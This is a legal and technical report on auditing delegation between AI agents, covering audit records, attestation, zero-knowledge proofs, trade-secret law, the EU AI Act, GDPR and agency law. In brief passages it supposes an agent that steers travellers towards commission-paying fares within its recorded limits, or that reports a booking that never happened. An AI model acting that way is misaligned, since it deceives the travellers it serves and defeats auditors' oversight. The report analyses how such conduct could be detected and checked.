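Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries about what companies could learn by joining such records. Visiting several airline websites reveals much less about a traveller than an instruction to find a flight that suits a medical condition and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. Flanagan also points out that a service can verify that an agent is authorised to do something without necessarily learning who authorised it.

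This is a strong reason to keep identities out of the records that most companies can see. Doing so would barely hinder an auditor investigating a refund, who needs to know that the agency received a 150-euro limit. The airline needs to know only that the agency could place the order.

### Limits of the architecture

Kühlewind and Birkholz name three problems that their architecture does not solve. The first is that a service may refuse to record what happened. If the airline kept no record of the request, the auditor would have only the agency's account of what it sent. The ticket and the card statement would still show the cabin and price, but not whether the airline's agent ignored a limit.

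The audit would also fail if everyone who runs the agents, the stores and the logs colluded on a false history, because no accurate record would remain to contradict it. Partial collusion is easier to deal with. If the agency and the airline both claimed that the traveller had approved 640 euros, they would still have to explain why the traveller's signed records contain no such approval.

The third problem is the alignment of the model behind the agent, meaning whether it pursues the aims that people intend. An agent could stay within every recorded limit and still steer travellers towards fares that pay a commission. If a rule prohibits this, an auditor may need to examine the agent's instructions or test its behaviour, but the four record types don't require anyone to allow either.

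The architecture therefore shows that a method can stay secret while an auditor answers questions about authority and action. To answer questions about the method itself, the auditor needs the provider to give someone access to it or prove something about it.

### Checking the method without publishing it

Three other techniques could do this while telling the client little about the method. They prove different things and require trust in different parties.

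| Technique | What it can establish | Who can rely on it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | A particular program ran unaltered | Anyone who trusts the chip and whoever has physical access to it | Special hardware and a modest slowdown |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model produced this output from this input | Anyone who can run the checking program | A long computation for each output |
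| Confidential access | Whatever an assessor can find by reading and testing | Anyone who trusts the assessor | Expert time and the provider's cooperation |

#### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware runs a program in a protected part of a chip, where the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change it. The chip then signs a measurement of the program, which provides strong attestation. The agency could load its prompts and logs into such a chip, along with a checking program the auditor had approved. The program would report whether a booking followed a rule without showing the auditor the prompts.

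The program can check only what someone has written a reliable test for. It could easily check whether the agent's request to the airline included the price limit. Checking whether a prompt encourages commission fares is harder, because the prompt might refer to "preferred partners" without mentioning commissions.

The protected mode adds fairly little computing overhead. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips, Zhu and colleagues found that it slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. The larger problem is that someone with physical access may be able to break the protection. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from servers with Intel and AMD protections. An attacker can use those keys to forge attestations.

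The agency under audit has this kind of access if it owns its servers. Running the agent in a cloud company's data centre would keep the agency away from the hardware, but the auditor would then have to trust the cloud company.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a mathematical statement without revealing the secret behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment c, which fixes its model's parameters w without revealing them. For an input x and output y, it then proves that it knows some w for which

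Com(w) = c and f(w, x) = y

where Com is the function that makes the commitment and f is the model's computation. A client who checks the proof learns that the committed model produced the output, but learns nothing else about the parameters. The provider could include its prompt in w and keep that secret too. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the proof has to cover the random choices as well.

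This would work well against providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, and it needs no trusted chip or assessor. But the proof doesn't show that the committed model is any good, and it covers only the computation. If the model writes "booking completed", the proof confirms that the model wrote those words, but there may be no booking.

Each proof also takes the provider time to compute. "zkLLM" (2024) reports proving a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If a booking agent called such a model 20 times and each proof took 15 minutes, the proofs would take five hours. "zkGPT" (2025) reports proving a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds.

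Both models are small by current standards. Proof methods have been getting faster, and a provider could prove a random sample of its answers after the work is done, so the amount of computation may become manageable for some uses. It is hard to justify for a cheap flight when the airline can easily confirm the booking.

#### Confidential access for an assessor

The third technique is to have an independent assessor sign a confidentiality agreement, read the agency's prompts and logs, and publish conclusions that omit trade secrets and personal data. The assessor could also run the agent with and without a suspicious instruction and compare the fares it chooses. This technique works better than the others when a motive is expressed in ordinary language.

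OpenAI opened its agents' transcripts to METR and Redwood Research for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. This shows that a developer can arrange such access quickly, but OpenAI agreed to it after a serious incident. An assessor who depends on a provider's invitation can examine only what the provider supplies, and has a reason to soften criticism if they hope to be invited again.

Outsiders also have to rely on the assessor's judgement, since they can't repeat the work. They can reduce this problem by having a second assessor read the same material, or by having someone other than the provider choose and pay the assessor, though both make the work more expensive.

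No assessor could read the records of every 150-euro booking, so the penalty for cheating has to make up for the bookings that nobody checks. If an agency gains g from cutting corners on a booking, and an assessor checks a share q of bookings, the penalty F has to satisfy

q · F > g

In the earlier example, a quick search earned the agency 1.50 euros more than a careful one. If an assessor checks one booking in 1,000 and always recognises a quick search, a penalty above 1,500 euros removes the agency's incentive to search quickly. If the assessor recognises only half of the quick searches it checks, the penalty has to exceed 3,000 euros.

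Hardware can extend an assessor's review to later bookings. Suppose an assessor reads the agency's prompt in confidence, finds no instruction to favour commissions and publishes the prompt's fingerprint. For each later booking, the agency's chip could attest that the agent was using a prompt with the same fingerprint. One reading would then cover thousands of bookings, and the assessor would need to read the prompt again only if it changed.

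That arrangement needs attestation for the agent as well as for the recording software. Many agencies rent their model from another company, so the agency could attest to its own prompt but not to the model that interprets it. The model's supplier would have to attest to the model separately. An update to the model could also change how the agent interprets an instruction the assessor had approved.

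### Progress towards a standard

The IETF has not adopted this architecture. The draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), first appeared in May, and its September version still has no formal standing in the IETF's standards process. Like all drafts of this kind, it expires after six months unless somebody updates or replaces it.

In May, Kühlewind (2026) submitted *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for an IETF "birds of a feather" session, where participants discuss whether to start a working group. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft joined her as proponents, and they expected about 100 people to attend. They proposed a new data model for audit records but otherwise planned mostly to extend existing IETF standards. They listed six groups with overlapping work, including those responsible for attestation, transparency logs and delegated access.

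The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July without giving a reason in the request's public history. It did hold a session on agent communication protocols in Vienna that month. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), the shows of hands there were not binding, and participants still had to confirm any consensus on a mailing list.

The IETF scheduled a 90-minute session on AUDIT in San Francisco in November, including half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and charter. Speakers were to present uses for individual users, for companies that set up cloud services and for audits of audio and text. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions. Flanagan mentions the session in her account of the meeting, but it is unclear whether participants agreed to form a working group.

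The draft builds its delegation chains largely on OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise one program to use an account on another service without sharing the password. One unresolved question is how to handle services that don't use OAuth. Sweeney (2026), an engineer at cred.ninja, asked the proponents for guidance on chains in which some services use cookies, API keys or their own session tokens.

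When a shopping agent such as Muse uses its customer's login, the shop receives no delegation record unless the agent provides one another way. An architecture that worked only with OAuth would not cover agents that already act through people's accounts, which could affect many ordinary purchases.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a related problem, how to identify AI agents and authorise them to act. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on this in February and received about 650 emailed responses. According to Biometric Update, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, told a conference that most respondents preferred adapting existing standards to inventing new ones. NIST is starting with baseline requirements for telling agents from people and establishing who delegated to them. Galluzzo also warned about "consent exhaustion"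 from too many requests for approval.

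## What the law lets a provider withhold, and who answers for the result

A booking agency that refuses to show its prompts can call them trade secrets, often correctly. But trade-secret law only stops other people from taking or leaking the prompts. The agency must still disclose them if another law, a court order or a contract requires it. Several such duties apply to handoffs, but under most of them the information goes to an authority, a court or a business partner, and the public never sees it.

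### What makes a method a trade secret

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must be secret, meaning that it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. Whoever controls it must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

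Prompts that the agency rewrote after hundreds of failed bookings would probably meet all three conditions, but the idea of searching several fare databases for the cheapest seat would not, because everyone in the trade knows it. The directive's preamble also mentions information about suppliers, and it treats information as valuable if disclosing it would harm the holder's business interests. A subcontractor's name could therefore qualify, and perhaps so could an instruction to favour fares that pay a commission.

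US law is similar. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects business and technical information that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Most states have their own version of these rules.

Neither system gives the owner an exclusive right to the method, so a competitor who independently writes the same prompts may use them. Both systems allow reverse engineering, or working out how something functions by examining it. Under the directive, anyone may observe, study and test a product that is on public sale or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. A client is probably allowed to plant defects in a file and count how many the agent finds, unless the provider's terms forbid testing.

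The directive refers to a "product or object", and no court appears to have decided whether that covers an agent that clients reach only through messages. The scale of the testing may also matter. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a bot to collect a huge number of public insurance quotes could be an improper way to acquire the database behind them. That ruling poses little risk to a client that sends a few dozen test requests, but it might affect a competitor that sends millions.

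An agency can also show its method to an auditor without losing protection. If the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and then leaks the prompts, the leak is unlawful under the directive.

### Where trade-secret protection stops

The directive does not override EU or national rules that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, to the public or to authorities in the public interest. It treats a disclosure as lawful if the law requires or allows it, and its preamble gives statutory audits as an example. The recipient may still have to keep the information confidential.

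It also protects people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. An employee who exposed a hidden instruction to overcharge travellers might be able to rely on this exception. The US act is narrower, giving immunity to someone who reports a suspected violation of law in confidence to a government official or a lawyer.

In a lawsuit over trade secret theft, judges can limit who reads the documents and attends the hearings, but at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers must have access. This part of the directive does not cover an ordinary refund claim, so a traveller who wanted the agency's logs in court would depend on national rules of evidence.

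### Which agents must keep logs

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. These include safety components of certain products covered by Annex I and systems for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that books holidays is not normally high-risk, but the agent in Google's launch example for A2A probably is, because it finds candidates for a software job.

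Under the act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. The company that operates a receiving agent may be a provider, a deployer or both.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who receives the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically (Article 12) | The system's developer and deployer; authorities on request | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
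| Keep those logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | As above | As above |
| Agree written terms with suppliers (Article 25) | The developer of the high-risk system | As above |
| Describe a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Developers who build on the model | 2 August 2025 |
| Keep business secrets confidential (Article 78) | Binds authorities and others who apply the act | 2 August 2025 |

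The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the later dates. It postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the dates for general-purpose models and confidentiality did not change.

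High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing an agent's underlying model might count as such a change, but the text does not settle this.

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. It does not list the fields a handoff log should contain. A recruitment agent could therefore keep a lawful log that omits the delegation behind each call, which is the gap Mishra and Sharad identified. The Omnibus places "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but sets no separate rules for what one agent must record when it passes work to another.

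The six-month minimum could also be too short. If a recruitment agent rejects an applicant in January and the applicant complains of discrimination in August, the company may already have deleted the log. The act requires companies to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so an authority could argue that six months was not enough for recruitment.

The articles on logging give authorities access to logs on request, but they give none to people on the other side of a handoff, such as a client or a rejected applicant. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only the data they strictly need.

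The Omnibus applies the same approach to investigations by the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises many systems whose developer also made the underlying model. A company facing a decision against it may read the office's file, subject to other companies' legitimate interest in their business secrets. The office may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

### What suppliers must tell one another

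Under Article 25(4), the developer of a high-risk system and a company that supplies an AI system, tool, service or component for it must have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the developer needs to comply with the act. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added AI models to the list and made breaches punishable by fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

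Suppose a recruitment system sends CVs over A2A to another company's agent, which scores them. That agent looks very much like a "service" used in a high-risk system. If it is, the recruitment company needs a written agreement before sending it work. Finding the agent through its Agent Card, which describes its skills, would hardly be enough. No court has yet applied the new wording to a remote agent.

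The agreement need not reveal the whole method. To comply with the act, the recruitment company might need to know the scoring agent's error rates and which kinds of CV it handles badly, and might need permission to test it. Often it would not need the prompts. There is an exception for suppliers who make tools or components public under a free and open-source licence, but it does not cover general-purpose AI models.

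A different rule applies when a company turns someone else's ordinary assistant into a high-risk system, for example by using it to reject job applicants. That company then takes on the duties of the system's developer. The original developer must cooperate, which can include supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that the assistant must not be turned into a high-risk system. Careful developers will probably include this restriction in their terms, and their customers will then get no help under this rule.

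Article 53 requires the maker of the underlying model to give developers who build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. This information includes the model's architecture, the inputs it accepts and the kinds of data it was trained on. The maker may still protect its trade secrets, and the article does not require it to reveal the model's reasoning on a particular task. The booking agency would receive this information as a developer, but would have no duty under Article 53 to pass it on to the traveller.

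### Passing on personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does more to limit undeclared re-delegation. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under Article 28, a processor may not bring in another processor without the controller's written authorisation.

Suppose an employer sends CVs to a screening company that works on its instructions, and the screening company's agent passes some of them to a translation agent at a third company. If the employer hasn't authorised the third company, the screening company has broken the law, even if the translations are perfect and nobody leaks anything. Calling the translator's identity a trade secret would not help, because the employer can't authorise a company it has never heard of.

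The employer can give general authorisation in advance. The screening company must then tell the employer about each new processor before using it, so that the employer can object. This requirement is hard to meet when agents choose partners while they work. If an agent finds a translator at 9:14 and sends it a CV at 9:15, the employer has no time to object. The practical solution is for the screening company to give the employer a list of possible partners beforehand and prevent its agent from using any others.

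Article 28 also requires the screening company to bind the translator to the same data-protection duties, and leaves the screening company fully liable to the employer if the translator breaks them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised in 2024 that controllers should have the identity of every processor in the chain readily available.

These rules do not cover every handoff. An agent that receives only two airports and a date may have no personal data. Article 28 also applies only between controllers and processors. The Board's guidelines treat a travel agency, an airline and a hotel that arrange a trip together as three separate controllers, so the agency does not need authorisation under Article 28 to give the traveller's name to the airline. It still needs a legal ground, such as having to issue the ticket.

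The traveller can still find out where the data went. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that people may ask a controller exactly who received their data. The controller may name only categories of recipients if it can't identify the recipients themselves, or if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. An agency that kept no record of its re-delegations might try to rely on the first exception, but the lack of records could itself breach its duty to show that it complies with the GDPR.

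### A secret credit score

The Court of Justice of the European Union's leading decision on secret methods is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a separate company. This is close to a handoff, since the phone company asked another company for a result and acted on it.

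CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic involved, and the company went to court, arguing that a trade secret allowed it to say no more. It lost in 2019 but supplied nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already disclosed enough.

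CK challenged that decision. The information she had received showed a very good credit score, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford 10 euros a month. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

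The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the company had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would do this, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet had to give an explanation even if its method was complex. It also had to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable score it had shown her.

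A company can give this kind of explanation without publishing its prompts. The screening company could change one detail of a CV, rerun its agent, and report that two more years of experience would have put the applicant on the shortlist. Because a language model's answers vary, the company would have to repeat the test several times. The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that merely sounds plausible, so a company that passes on a justification the model wrote after the decision may not have met its duty.

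The Court also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a country may not set the outcome in advance. According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court still decides CK's dispute, but the ruling binds other national courts that face a similar question.

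The right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Automatic rejection of a job application would normally qualify, but an overpriced plane ticket probably would not. Leaving the last step to a client doesn't always exempt the receiving company. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score.

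The Court of Justice of the European Union did not say how soon a company must take a claimed secret to the authority, and it did not have to consider a controller that cannot see the method. If the screening company is only a processor, the employer must give the applicant the explanation but may have only a score. The employer would need a contract that requires the screening company to supply the rest of the information the explanation requires.

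### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, agency is a relationship in which one person (the agent) agrees to act on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that American courts often follow, says that an agent must make reasonable efforts to give the principal facts that are material to the agent's duties or that the agent knows the principal would want. The agent may withhold a fact if sharing it would break a stronger duty to someone else. An agent needs the principal's consent to take a benefit from a third party for a transaction made on the principal's behalf.

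If the booking agency owed the traveller these duties, it would have to tell the traveller, before spending 640 euros, that it could find no seat under 150, and it would have to disclose any commission. It would not have to disclose its prompts, because the duty covers facts about the job, not everything the agent knows about its own methods. A2A lets the receiving agent decide whether to pause for approval, so the law of agency could require a warning here that the protocol does not.

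A company does not become its client's legal agent by calling its software an agent. Travel agencies, for example, often act for the airline, and others sell tickets on their own account. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers owed those customers no duty of loyalty, because the dealers were pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One customer still won, because the size of an undisclosed commission helped make his loan unfair under consumer-credit law. A provider can also narrow its duties in its terms of service.

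Under agency law, an agent may appoint a sub-agent only with the principal's authority, which can be implied, for example by the custom of the trade. Under the *Restatement*, the agent is then responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. In England, the principal usually has no contract with the sub-agent and has to claim from the agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose the same chain of claims for AI agents.

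The software is not part of that chain, because a legal agent has to be a person or organisation that can consent to act, owe duties and pay damages. A program can do none of these, and the *Restatement* treats it as a tool of whoever uses it. Many US states have adopted rules under which two programs can form a binding contract without any person reviewing it, but the contract binds the people or companies using them.

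In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The decision does not bind other courts, but few are likely to disagree with it.

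It is harder to say whose knowledge counts when no person was paying attention. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side knew of the other's mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew, because the program did only what he had written it to do. Nobody can predict a language model's actions so exactly, and the ruling does not settle what happens when a model has information that nobody at its company knows.

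### Who pays for the ticket

No court appears to have decided a dispute over a chain of AI agents belonging to different companies, but ordinary contract law is fairly clear about the business-class ticket. The agency dropped the price limit it had accepted, so the traveller's claim is against the agency, whatever the reason for the omission.

The airline is probably not liable, because a buyer's private limit does not normally affect a seller who had no reason to know of it. If the traveller's own software had left out the limit, the traveller would have to claim against the software's supplier, whose terms may exclude most of its liability. EU law on unfair terms stops businesses from enforcing some exclusions against consumers.

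The size of the claim depends on what fares were on sale that day, which only other companies know. Damages for breach of contract usually aim to put the customer where proper performance would have left them. If the agency could have bought a seat for 150 euros, the traveller has lost 490. If no such seat existed, the agency should have bought nothing, and a traveller who doesn't take the flight can claim the whole 640. The traveller therefore needs a record of the fares more than they need a record of the agency's reasoning.

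A new EU directive on product liability, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It would not help here, because it covers injury, property damage and loss of data but not an excessive price. Its rules on evidence are still instructive, because they let a court order a company to disclose evidence while protecting its trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The European Commission proposed comparable rules for fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew them in 2025.

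### Writing an audit into the contract

Businesses can agree on similar rules in their contracts. The example clauses below are for a company that books staff flights through the agency.

| Clause | Effect on the 640-euro ticket |
|---|---|
| The agency keeps every order it sends to a subcontractor for two years | The agency has to keep the order that omits the limit |
| The agency obtains the same promise from its subcontractors | The airline keeps the order it received, which the auditor can compare |
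| After a complaint, an independent auditor may read these records in confidence | The company learns who dropped the limit without seeing any prompts |
| If the agency can't produce an order, the parties assume that it contained no limit | The agency gains nothing by deleting the order |

The second clause matters because a contract binds only those who sign it. The company can demand the agency's records but has no agreement with the airline about record-keeping. Unless the agency has obtained a promise from the airline, the company can audit only the agency. The fourth clause protects the company most, because it still helps when a record is missing.

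An audit clause should also specify what the auditor may examine. A clause covering "records relating to the booking" might not include the agency's standing prompts, and the agency would argue that it doesn't. If the company cares about hidden commissions, it should ask for an explicit promise that the agent will not favour bookings that earn them, and for a right to have the auditor test the agent.

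The law requires audit clauses in some contracts. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor's contract must allow the controller, or an auditor it appoints, to carry out audits and inspections. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires rights of access, inspection and audit in contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions. Those contracts must also specify whether the supplier may subcontract the work. A bank that delegates such a function to another company's agent therefore can't let that company withhold everything about how the agent works.

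A private traveller has no comparable right and can't negotiate the agency's terms. Even with an audit clause, an investigation could easily cost more than the 490 euros in dispute. The traveller's best evidence is probably the receipt and their own software's copy of the request.
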